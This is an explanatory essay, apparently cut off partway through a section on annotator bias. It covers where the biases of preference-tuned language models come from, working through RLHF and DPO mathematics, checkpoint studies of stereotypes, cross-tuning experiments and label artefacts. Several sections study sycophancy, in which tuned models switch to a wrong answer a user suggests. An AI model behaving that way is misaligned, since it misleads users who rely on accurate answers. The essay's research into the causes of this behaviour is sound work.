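# Where the Biases of Preference-Tuned Language Models Come From, and How to Find Out

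## What does it mean to say that preference optimisation introduces a bias?

Preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a large corpus, and usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Part of its appeal is that people can often pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write a very good one. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a simpler alternative.

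Preference-tuned models often show tendencies that nobody asked for, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, padding their answers, or overusing lists. Saying that preference optimisation introduced these biases doesn't identify their source, because a bias could enter at any of the procedure's several steps, or could have been in the model beforehand. It is also not obvious when a changed habit counts as a bias.

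### From two responses to a trained model

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. The developer starts from a model that has finished SFT, known as the reference model, and samples two responses from it. One gives the time and a tip about cooling the egg, in 30 words. The other gives the same time and tip, then adds 120 words about altitude, freshness and peeling. An annotator picks the longer one. The prompt, the two responses and the annotator's choice make up one preference pair, in which the long response is "chosen" and the short one "rejected".

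*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure in this form, with the SFT model writing both responses and people judging them. A separate teacher model may write the responses instead, and an AI judge may replace the human annotator. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers the options for who writes and who judges the pairs.

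The developer now needs some rule that connects verdicts to quality. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has a score r and the chance that an annotator prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give even odds. If 70 annotators out of 100 pick the long egg answer, its score must be about 0.85 above the short one's. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the predictions, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The model also assumes that preferences fit on a single scale. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that real preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and no set of scores can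 reproduce that.

In RLHF, the developer uses the pairs to fit a reward model, a neural network (often the SFT model with an extra layer) that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network so that its scores make the annotators' verdicts as probable as possible. For a prompt x, the loss on one pair is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. The trained reward model can score any response, including the great majority that annotators never read.

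The last step is to train the language model itself against those scores. In this role the model goes by the name of policy, written π(y|x): the probability it gives to response y when the prompt is x. The developer looks for the policy that does best on this objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, π_ref. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the reference model would rarely give. β is the weight of the penalty, so a larger β means weaker optimisation. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use β for the inverse quantity,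 so in their formulas a larger β means stronger optimisation. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, note that the reference model is in practice the SFT model, so the policy stays near its starting point.

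This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Apart from this scaling, the formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with its reward. A response that the reference model would never give therefore still has zero probability. In this idealised form, preference optimisation reweights the responses the model could already give.

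Some invented figures show how strong the reweighting can be. Suppose the two egg answers are the only possible ones, the reference model gives the long one 20% of the time, and the reward gap is the 0.85 from before. With the same annotator verdicts, the optimal policy gives the long answer 37% of the time when β = 1, 58% when β = 0.5, and more than 99% when β = 0.1.

Real policies only approximate this optimum. Text comes in discrete units, so the developer cannot simply follow the gradient of the objective through the sampled responses. Instead, the developer uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

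DPO gets rid of both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward part is Z(x), a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is the implicit reward,

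r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

which anyone who has both models can calculate for any response. DPO puts the implicit reward where the reward model's score used to be and trains the policy directly on the pairs:

DPO loss = −log σ(r̂(x, chosen) − r̂(x, rejected)), averaged over all pairs

At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the predicted chance of the annotator's choice is one half. The updates then raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and they are strongest for pairs that the policy still has in the wrong order. In the egg example, with verdicts split 70 to 30, the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 0.85. The reward model would have learned the same gap, which leads to the same policy. This equivalence assumes a policy that can represent any distribution and has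 all the data it needs. With real networks and finite data, RLHF and DPO can produce different policies.

A reward model can also be used without any further training. In best-of-N, the developer draws N responses from the reference model, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. Both N here and 1/β in training measure optimisation pressure, which is how strongly the procedure favours high reward. If the reference model gives the long egg answer 20% of the time and the reward model always scores it higher, best-of-4 returns the long answer 59% of the time and best-of-16 97% of the time.

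### Biased compared with what?

The egg model now writes longer answers. Whether this is a bias depends on the standard used for comparison. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) use the word neutrally for any deviation from a standard, and stress that the same thing can be biased by one standard and not by another. For example, a self-driving car trained only on data from Pittsburgh may fit that city's driving habits and still be biased as a car for the whole United States. They argue that anyone who alleges a bias has to specify the standard and consider where the bias comes from.

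The deviation should also be systematic. In *Bias*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly defines a bias as a systematic, non-random departure from a norm or standard of correctness. On this account, a model has acquired a bias if its answers run longer across all sorts of prompts, but not if it rambles once in a thousand answers for no reason anyone can find. A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that the account also counts plain incompetence as bias, such as that of a basketball referee who always makes the same wrong call against both teams alike. The objection is fair as a point about the word's ordinary meaning, but it matters less when tracing where a model's tendency came from, because the search is the same whether we call the tendency a bias or a consistent mistake.

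To trace a bias, we define it as a systematic departure from a stated standard. With preference optimisation, people easily confuse three such standards.

The simplest baseline is the behaviour of the reference model. If both models are given the same prompts, any consistent difference between their answers, such as in word count, is a bias relative to the reference. This comparison doesn't require anyone to decide what a good answer looks like, but it counts every success of the training as a bias and misses any fault the reference model already had. Training is also often meant to move the model away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be aware of it, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers.

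One can instead define bias by what annotators prefer, so that a model is biased if its answers differ from the ones people like the annotators would pick. This definition is still ambiguous when annotators disagree. If 70% of them prefer the long egg answer, a model that always gives the long answer matches the majority's preference but gives long answers more often than annotators choose them. The model is unbiased if the standard is the majority's choice, but heavily biased if the model is supposed to reflect the spread of opinion.

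Another standard is what annotators would endorse on reflection, given enough time, checked facts and some idea of what had swayed them. People have preferences about their own preferences, a complication that Lambert also discusses. An annotator working fast may mistake a long answer for a thorough one, and may be unhappy to find this out. Most critics who complain about padding or flattery probably have this standard in mind, and it is also the hardest to measure. Researchers have to rely on substitutes such as slower judgements, expert judgements, checkable facts or written guidelines, and annotators might still disagree however long they reflected.

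Suppose that tuning takes a model's average answer to cooking questions from 50 words to 150. That is a bias relative to the reference model. Suppose also that new annotators, reading at their normal working speed, prefer the 150-word answers both to the old ones and to anything longer. The model is then unbiased relative to their actual preferences. But if the same annotators go through the extra 100 words, ask themselves whether they would use any of it, and switch to the short answers, the model is biased relative to what they endorse on reflection, even though its training accurately reproduced their earlier judgement.

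Whether the lengthening counts as a bias by each standard also depends on the details of the example. If the questions are about medicines, and the short answers left out a warning, people would on reflection prefer the longer answers, and the lengthening would be a bias only relative to the reference model. If the average climbs to 400 words, which is longer than even hurried annotators like, the lengthening is a bias by all of these standards.

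The labels are not enough to determine which standard to use. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) says they indicate which response is preferred "but not why". Whoever chose the long egg answer may have valued the advice about altitude or may only have liked that it looked like more effort, and the label would be the same. The problem appears in mathematical form in *BA-DPO* (2026), a method that gives each annotator a parameter for how much they favour a declared attribute, which could be length. The votes determine each annotator's bias relative to the others', but they leave one direction undetermined, and that direction sets how often the trained policy shows the attribute. If all annotators lean towards long answers by the same amount, their votes look just like those of impartial judges in a world where long answers really are better, so distinguishing the two cases requires information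 from outside the votes.

### Six possible sources, and how to separate them

Once the standard is clear, there are six places to look for the source of a bias.

- The reference model may have had the tendency before preference optimisation began.
- The labels may favour a feature such as length, because annotators or AI judges reward it for its own sake.
- The choice of responses to compare may teach a bias even when every label is right, for instance if the better answers in the data also happen to be the longer ones.
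- The reward model may depart from the annotators it imitates, since it has to guess at scores for responses that nobody has judged.
- Optimisation pressure may turn a slight lean in the reward into a marked habit in the policy, as in the egg example when β fell.
- The training objective may add a tilt of its own, through the form of the loss.

Attribution means finding how much of a bias is due to each of these. Comparing the model before and after tuning is not enough, because it shows only the combined effect of everything in between. To learn the effect of one link in the chain, an experimenter has to change that link, keep the others the same, train again, and measure the same tendency in both resulting models.

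We can test the effect of the labels by having different people judge the same pairs, while keeping the prompts, responses, reference model, loss and β fixed. We can test the effect of optimisation pressure by varying β or N with the same reward model, and the effect of the objective by training on the same pairs from the same starting point with a different loss. If the average answer drops from 150 words to 80 when only the labels change, then the change in labels caused the 70-word difference under the conditions of that experiment.

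The conditions matter because the links interact. In the egg example with β = 0.5, the share of long answers rises from 20% to 58%. If the annotators had split evenly, the reward gap would have been zero and the share would have stayed at 20% for any β. If β had been enormous, the share would have stayed at 20% whatever the annotators preferred. Removing either the lean in the labels or the optimisation removes the entire rise, so crediting each with its full effect would account for 200% of the rise. It makes more sense to ask what would have happened if one link had been different and the others had stayed the same. Shapira and colleagues complain that earlier research on sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken view, often leaves unclear whether the cause is the learned reward, the optimisation algorithm or the interaction between them.

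Some links are also hard to change alone. The reference model often generates the responses, so changing it also changes the preference pairs. An experimenter can reuse the old pairs, but then the new model is trained on text it would seldom have generated, which is another change. Replacing RLHF with DPO both alters the loss and removes the separate reward model, and either change could cause a difference between the resulting models.

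## Was the bias already there before preference optimisation?

The reference model is the natural place to start looking. By the exact solution given above, when two responses earn the same reward, the policy keeps whatever ratio of probabilities the reference model had between them. A bias on which the reward takes no side should therefore pass through preference optimisation intact, and anyone who tests only the finished model may blame the training for it. (The reward may take a side even where the annotators did not, since reward models can inherit values from their own pretraining.)

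A bias that predates preference optimisation may already be present in the base model, which has only been pretrained, or SFT may have introduced it. The difference matters because a developer can replace an SFT dataset far more cheaply than a pretraining corpus.

### Measuring every checkpoint

Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. Each copy, or checkpoint, is a working model, so a researcher can give all of them the same test and see when a bias appears. If the score is the same just before and just after DPO, then DPO did not change the bias on balance. Researchers can only do this if the developer publishes the whole series of checkpoints, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo 2 models. Those models go through pretraining, a shorter "mid-training" on selected data, SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which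 rewards answers that a program can check.

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured social stereotypes in more than 780 checkpoints from OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and from several sets of models that had only been pretrained. One of their two main tests, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,677 pairs of sentences, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length. The other, StereoSet, uses the same kind of comparison. Neither test requires the model to answer anything, so both also work on checkpoints that cannot yet follow an instruction.

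These are the CrowS-Pairs scores of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model at the main stages:

| Checkpoint | All pairs | Gender | Race or colour | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.461 | 0.569 | 0.526 | 0.384 |
| Pretraining, step 130,000 | 0.581 | 0.634 | 0.585 | 0.509 |
| End of pretraining | 0.597 | 0.647 | 0.594 | 0.532 |
| End of mid-training | 0.598 | 0.622 | 0.600 | 0.532 |
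| After SFT | 0.591 | 0.647 | 0.567 | 0.565 |
| After DPO | 0.599 | 0.659 | 0.563 | 0.579 |
| Final model, after RLVR | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.563 | 0.579 |

Most of the rise came in the first 130,000 steps, or 6.8% of pretraining, and nearly two-thirds of it within the first 10,000. DPO then changed the overall score by a net 14 pairs out of 1,677, or 0.8 points. With that many pairs, the 95% interval around a single score extends more than two points on either side, so this change is hard to distinguish from no change. Scores on StereoSet and for the larger models followed the same pattern of an early rise and a long plateau.

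The overall score hides opposing changes in individual categories. Between the end of mid-training and the final model, the gender and nationality scores rose by three to five points, while the race score fell by almost four. Most of the change happened during SFT. DPO accounts for a net change of four gender pairs, two race pairs and three nationality pairs.

There is also good evidence that the stereotypes came from the pretraining text. Yahia and colleagues counted how often the words in each stereotype occur near one another in a sample of the corpus. From step 2,000 onwards, the model's preference for a stereotype tended to be stronger where the corpus association was stronger. In 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data, final CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52% to almost 60%. In ten smaller models that differed only in their random seed, the scores varied by about four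 points. The choice of pretraining data therefore affected the score much more than OLMo 2's DPO stage did.

The untrained model, whose weights are random, scored 0.461 overall and only 0.207 on the pairs about religion. It cannot have learned any bias about religion, so the wording and length of the sentences must have produced those scores. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't reliably indicate an absence of bias, and changes between checkpoints are safer to interpret than distances from 0.5.

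It is also easy to compare the wrong checkpoints. Researchers usually download a developer's "base" and "instruct" models and attribute the difference to post-training. But for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, post-training did not start from the released base model. The instruct model's weights are almost identical to those of the last mid-training checkpoint in the series (median cosine similarity 0.995, where 1 means the same direction) and unrelated to those of the released base model (similarity about zero). The two possible starting points happen to have similar stereotype scores, but on another measure, researchers could have mistaken a difference between two separate training runs for an effect of post-training.

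### Exchanging the instruction data

A series of checkpoints shows when a tendency appears, but not always where it comes from. Research on cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists study in people, provides an example.

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) compared base models with their tuned versions on three such biases: the certainty effect, a preference for a sure gain over a risky one that is worth more on average; belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one believes its conclusion; and the decoy effect. They wrote control and treatment prompts that differed in the element that triggers the bias, then scored each model from −1 to 1 by how much more often it chose the target answer under treatment. On one form of belief bias, the base model T5 scored −0.03 and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-T5, scored 0.50.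 On the certainty effect, GPT-3 scored 0.00, an instruction-tuned successor scored 0.24, and a successor also trained with RLHF scored 0.67. Results for the decoy effect were less consistent. The researchers concluded that tuning introduces or amplifies these biases.

Two years later, three of the same researchers came to a different view in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025). They noticed that another model, OLMo-7B, changed in the opposite direction, with its score on the same form of belief bias falling from 0.04 to −0.32 after instruction tuning. Both base models had scored near zero, but their tuned versions scored far apart. The difference came either from the instruction datasets or from how the two pretrained models responded to tuning.

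To find out, they swapped the instruction datasets, a design they call cross-tuning. They tuned both T5 and OLMo on T5's usual instruction data, Flan, and on OLMo's, Tulu-2, repeating each of the four combinations with three random seeds. They then scored every resulting model on 32 cognitive biases and treated its scores as a vector. These vectors should cluster by dataset if the instruction data determine the biases, and by base model if pretraining does.

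The models grouped more by base model than by instruction data. The silhouette score, which compares each model's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group and has a maximum of 1, was 0.104 when the models were grouped by pretraining, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random. On the biases where OLMo and T5 had moved in opposite directions, most of the OLMo-based models stayed negative and most of the T5-based models stayed positive, whichever instruction data they were tuned on. Models also grouped more by base than by data in a second set, which consisted of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned on two shared datasets.

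So the biases group more by pretraining than by instruction data, but 0.104 is a low score, and much of the variation comes from neither. When the researchers retuned a model on its original data and averaged over three seeds, the bias scores correlated only moderately with those of the original tuned model (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). When they used finer-grained vectors, with a score for each scenario, grouping by instruction data also became statistically significant, though it was still weaker than grouping by pretraining. "Pretraining" also covers more than the training text here, because T5 and OLMo differ in architecture and size too. The tuning was also lighter than the original. It adjusted only a small set of added weights (a method known as LoRA) and used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples, so the results may understate the effect of a full dataset.

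The experiment also uses no preference pairs. It tests whether instruction data can override a pretrained model, and preference optimisation might behave differently. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, come closer to testing that. They trained all eight combinations of two starting models, two preference datasets and two algorithms (DPO and PPO). They then tested the models' tact by asking what a speaker should say about a friend's cake that deserves one star out of five. From the answers, they estimated how much weight each model put on being informative, on being kind, and on appearing to be one or the other. The choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset or the algorithm, and the largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. However, both starting models were instruct versions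 that had already gone through their developers' preference optimisation, so whatever survived the new training could have come from pretraining or from that earlier preference optimisation.

### Looking inside the model

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, so some researchers compare a model's internal computations before and after tuning. Yahia and colleagues did this for stereotypes using activation patching. They measured bias as the difference between the per-token log probabilities the model gives to two contrasting sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent", averaged over many such pairs.

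The procedure has three runs. In the clean run, the researchers run the model on both sentences normally and record the activations, the numbers that each layer computes at each word. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the representation of "Italy", which weakens the cue for the stereotype. In the patched run, they keep the noise but restore one recorded activation, at one word and one layer. If the preference for the stereotype returns, that activation was carrying it. For gender stereotypes in OLMo 2 1B before post-training, the difference was 0.241 in the clean run and 0.145 in the corrupted run. Restoring the first layer's activation at the group word recovered 70% of that drop.

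To compare the models before and after post-training, they inserted the base model's activation into the tuned model, and then did the reverse. This transplant should have failed if post-training had rebuilt the way the model represents the stereotype. It worked about as well as the model's own activation in OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. At the first layer, the share of the loss recovered differed by no more than 2.4 percentage points. The strength of the preference changed slightly, by between −9% and +14% depending on the model and the type of stereotype. Three of the nine changes were statistically distinguishable from zero, and all three were increases.

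This result fits the checkpoint scores well, but it is weaker evidence than it may look. The noise removed only about 40% of the gender preference in OLMo 2, so the rest must depend on something other than the representation of the group word. Post-training also changes the weights so little that exchanging activations would probably work for many properties of the model, including some that tuning had altered. The evidence would be stronger if the result were compared with a transplant for a behaviour that post-training clearly changed.

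Following misleading cues is a good candidate for such a behaviour. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to the base and instruct versions of five models, with and without a cue that pointed to a wrong answer. The cue might be a user's remark that the answer is C, an irrelevant fact, a set of wrongly answered examples, or a fake earlier turn in which the model had already given the wrong answer. When a model answered correctly without the cue, they counted a flip if it switched to the cue's answer with the cue present, and a resisted case if it was still correct.

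The base version of Llama 3.1 8B flipped in 11 cases and resisted in 3,162, while the instruct version flipped in 5,953 and resisted in 6,733. Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. Qwen2.5 did not. Its base model flipped in more than half of the cases, and more often than its instruct version. This could be because earlier instruct models had filtered some of its pretraining data and written some of it, according to Qwen's technical report, but Gupta and colleagues could not test this explanation. If it is right, a model labelled "base" may already have learned from a tuned one.

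They then looked for the tendency inside the models. In a tuned model, they averaged the activations over the flipped cases and subtracted the average over the resisted cases, which gave a direction in the space of activations. The position of a new case along this direction predicted whether the model would flip. They measured the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a random flipped case ranks above a random resisted one, where guessing scores 0.5. The tuned models averaged between 0.69 and 0.82 on datasets not used to find the direction. Subtracting the direction from the activations corrected 7% to 20% of the flips, while subtracting a random direction corrected under 5%. The direction therefore affects the answers, though most flips remained after it was removed.

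Most base models flip too rarely to supply such a contrast. The researchers therefore labelled each prompt by whether the tuned model flipped or resisted, then tested whether the base model's activations on the same prompts separated the two groups. Differences in question difficulty could also separate the groups, so they repeated the test with the cue removed. In the four base models other than Qwen's, the cue improved the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.09. In the tuned models, the AUROC was 0.20 to 0.31 above chance, and the researchers conclude that tuning strengthens the direction three- to fivefold.

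That ratio is rough because it compares an improvement over a control with an improvement over chance. The borrowed labels also favour the tuned model, because they describe its behaviour. A comparison by type of cue is more informative. For a user's suggested answer, the base models reached an AUROC of 0.70 with the cue and 0.54 without it, compared with 0.83 in the tuned models. For the other cues, the base models averaged 0.54 with the cue and 0.52 without it, compared with 0.73 after tuning. So something in the base models responds to a user's suggestion, but there is hardly any trace of a response to the other cues.

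### Did tuning create the bias or bring it to the surface?

Stereotypes seem to come from the base model and cue-following from tuning, but this difference may reflect how each was measured. The stereotype tests compare the probabilities of two sentences, which is what a base model learns to estimate. The cue-following test requires the model to answer a question with a letter. A base model may already tend to follow cues but lack the skill to answer in this format. If so, cue-following jumps after tuning because the model has learned to answer, and tuning has only revealed an existing bias.

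Yahia and colleagues also tried BBQ, a multiple-choice test for stereotypes. The early checkpoints often gave no valid answer, and the 1B and 7B models strongly favoured particular answer letters whatever the question. This kept their BBQ bias scores near zero, even though the sentence comparisons showed a clear bias in the same models. Relying on BBQ alone would have dated the stereotypes much too late.

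Cross-tuning results suggest the same for cognitive biases. T5 and OLMo both scored near zero before tuning, and the direction of their bias afterwards depended mostly on the base model. The 2025 paper's explanation is that pretraining creates a "latent" bias, which tuning then brings out. However, nobody observed the latent bias directly. Pretraining might equally well leave a model with no such bias but make it prone to learn one from almost any instruction data. The difference matters little to a developer choosing a base model, but only the first possibility would justify saying that the bias was already there.

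The objection partly applies to the behavioural counts in the cue-following study. The base models gave far fewer usable cases than the tuned ones, and OLMo 2's base model gave none when the prompt contained a misleading argument. The usable cases are also suspect. On one small set of prompts, the base versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo each resisted the cue exactly 81 times and never followed it. Four different models are unlikely to have learned exactly the same number of answers, so it is more likely that they all gave one letter to every question. A model that always answers A is correct whenever A is the right answer, and no cue changes its answer, so it would look perfectly resistant to pressure even though its answers don't depend on the question.

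The remaining evidence is internal and doesn't depend on what the model answers. It suggests that later training at least partly surfaced an existing tendency to follow a user's suggestions, which base models already register to some extent. For the other cues, base models seem to have little for training to surface, so training probably created the tendency. This is only a guess, because a base model that isn't treating the prompt as a question may not represent the cue at the last token before the answer, where the researchers looked. A cleaner test would first teach the base model to answer multiple-choice questions using examples without cues, then introduce the cues. If the model followed them at once, the tendency was already there. If it followed them only after ordinary instruction tuning, the instruction data taught it.

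Even if tuning created the habit in OLMo 2, preference optimisation was probably not the stage responsible. Gupta and colleagues repeated their measurements on the checkpoints between the base and final models. Among questions that the model answered correctly without a cue, the share on which the cue flipped its answer rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT, before DPO had begun. By then the internal direction was nearly as predictive as in the final model (an AUROC of 0.755 against 0.759). Most of OLMo 2's cue-following was therefore already present in the reference model from which DPO started. This is only one training run, however, and in OLMo 2's successor, OLMo 3, sycophancy jumped at the DPO stage.

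### When the preference pairs take no side

Models' opinions also change a lot during SFT and only a little afterwards. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on contested topics throughout post-training, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38. SFT on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15. The creators of these datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions and did not intend to teach them views on immigration.

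Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two popular preference datasets and report minimal drift, which somewhat understates their results. On one of the datasets, support on the topic of climate change rose by 0.20 under PPO and by 0.27 under SimPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't use a reference model. Those shifts are not far below the 0.38 from SFT. Still, many of the other shifts were around 0.1 or less, and the researchers' explanation is plausible. In most pairs the chosen and rejected responses took much the same stance and differed in tone or length, so the labels contained little information about values.

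The researchers tested this with sharply contrasting pairs. For each of 9,453 prompts, a model wrote one response in favour of a position and one against it, and the researchers labelled one side as chosen. When the supportive responses were chosen, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53 in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, while SimPO raised it by 0.15 and PPO not at all. With the labels reversed, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, which had been rare after SFT. Preference optimisation can therefore change a model's values a good deal if the pairs differ in values and the algorithm and its settings allow it.

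Yahia and colleagues infer from the flat stereotype scores in OLMo 2 that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. But if the DPO pairs seldom contrast a stereotyped response with a similar one that lacks only the stereotype, the theory predicts flat scores, and they are weak evidence of what suitable pairs could achieve.

Researchers can get around the uncertainty over a bias's origin by planting one deliberately and seeing what later training does to it. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that each training stage starts from the model the previous stage produced, so a single sequence of stages isn't enough to separate what a stage does from what it inherits. They took survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers, and used SFT to produce eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each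 trained on a different mixture of the two parties' majority answers. The models ranged from never siding with the Democratic majority to doing so 99% of the time. They then trained each version further, again using every mixture.

A second round of SFT on nearly even data could bring all eleven versions back to an even split. DPO on evenly divided pairs left each model near where it had started, as the exact solution predicts. DPO needed a clear majority of pairs favouring the opposing side to bring a strongly partisan model back to the middle, and this majority had to be larger when the planted preference was stronger.

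Some training sequences that included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, could not restore the balance from certain starting points, whatever the mixture of data. GRPO learns from differences in reward among the answers the model samples. A model that gives the same partisan answer every time produces no such differences, so GRPO has almost nothing to learn from.

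## How do annotators and AI judges put bias into the labels?

Preference optimisation can change a model substantially when the labels consistently favour one side, as the experiments with sharply contrasting pairs showed. In those experiments, the researchers chose the side deliberately. In ordinary preference data, the labels can also favour one side because of a label artefact, a regularity that comes from how people or AI judges made their choices rather than from the quality of the responses.

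Label artefacts can arise in at least four ways. Most annotators may share a taste, such as a liking for agreement, length or a confident tone. Groups of annotators may want different things. Annotators may have no settled opinion about a pair of responses and pick one anyway. Annotators' judgement may also shift during a session, for instance because they are tired or distressed. Recruiting more annotators averages out random choices but does not remove a shared taste.

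### Tastes that most annotators share

The best-known evidence is about agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. Each feature φ took the value +1, −1 or 0, depending on whether response A had more of it, response B did, or neither. They then fitted a logistic regression to the annotators' choices:

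P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the score difference split into 23 named parts. Each coefficient α estimates how much one feature affects the choice when the other 22 are equal. On held-out pairs, the regression predicted 71.3% of the choices correctly. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset predicted about 72%, so the 23 features seem to capture most of what a large model could learn from these labels.

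Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response won, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped a response win. No single feature had a large effect, and the biggest raised a response's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. The regression may understate these effects somewhat, because its prior pulls every coefficient towards zero.

A more serious weakness of the design is that nobody varied the features. Users are often right, so a response that matches their beliefs is often a good one, and the regression can separate agreement from quality only as well as GPT-4 could judge truthfulness. Agreement may also correlate with some trait that is not among the 23 features.

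Sharma and colleagues therefore tested directly whether crowdworkers prefer a response that corrects a user to one that agrees. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. One response corrected the user and explained the mistake, and the other agreed. To make the agreeing response as persuasive as they could, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without access to the internet. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

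These crowdworkers did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so the agreeable response was not flattering them. Their errors seem to come more from failing to spot a well-argued falsehood than from liking agreement. Either cause would train a model to agree with mistaken users, but more time and fact-checking tools should help only the annotators who were fooled. A confident tone might also fool annotators, though this experiment did not vary tone separately.

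The preference for length and formatting is easier to see. MultiPref, a public dataset that records who made each judgement, has 30,847 judgements by 227 annotators. *BA-DPO* reports that when one response was at least 50% longer than the other, the longer one won about 73% of the time, and that responses with Markdown formatting beat plain ones about as often. Training a half-billion-parameter model on these labels with DPO lengthened its average answer from 289 tokens to 385, but the share of answers with Markdown rose only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between training runs.

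So two equally strong biases in the labels had very different effects on what the model wrote. The model had still learned something about formatting, though this wasn't visible in its answers. Its implicit reward predicted the annotators' choices better when the two responses differed in formatting than when they did not.

### Why votes cannot reveal a shared taste

It is tempting to subtract the 73% preference for long answers as bias, but some of the longer answers were presumably better. BA-DPO tries to separate the two with its bias parameter, written θ_k for annotator k. If r is the quality of a response, the chance that annotator k picks a long response over a short one is

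P(k picks long) = σ(r(long) − r(short) + θ_k)

When both responses are long or both are short, the bias cancels and only quality counts.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe each judge many pairs like the egg answers, with one long and one short response and the same difference in quality every time. Ana picks the long answer 50% of the time, Ben 73% and Chloe 88%. Together they pick it 70% of the time, the same split as in the original egg example. For their choices to come out this way, the sum of the quality gap and the annotator's bias must be 0 for Ana, 1 for Ben and 2 for Chloe. All of these accounts fit:

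| Account | Quality advantage of long answers | Ana's bias | Ben's bias | Chloe's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length adds nothing | 0 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Length adds something | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Length adds a lot | +2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

In every row, Ben's lean towards length is 1 greater than Ana's, and Chloe's is 1 greater than Ben's. We can work out these differences from the votes, but not whether Ana is impartial and the others like padding, or Chloe is impartial and the others undervalue thoroughness.

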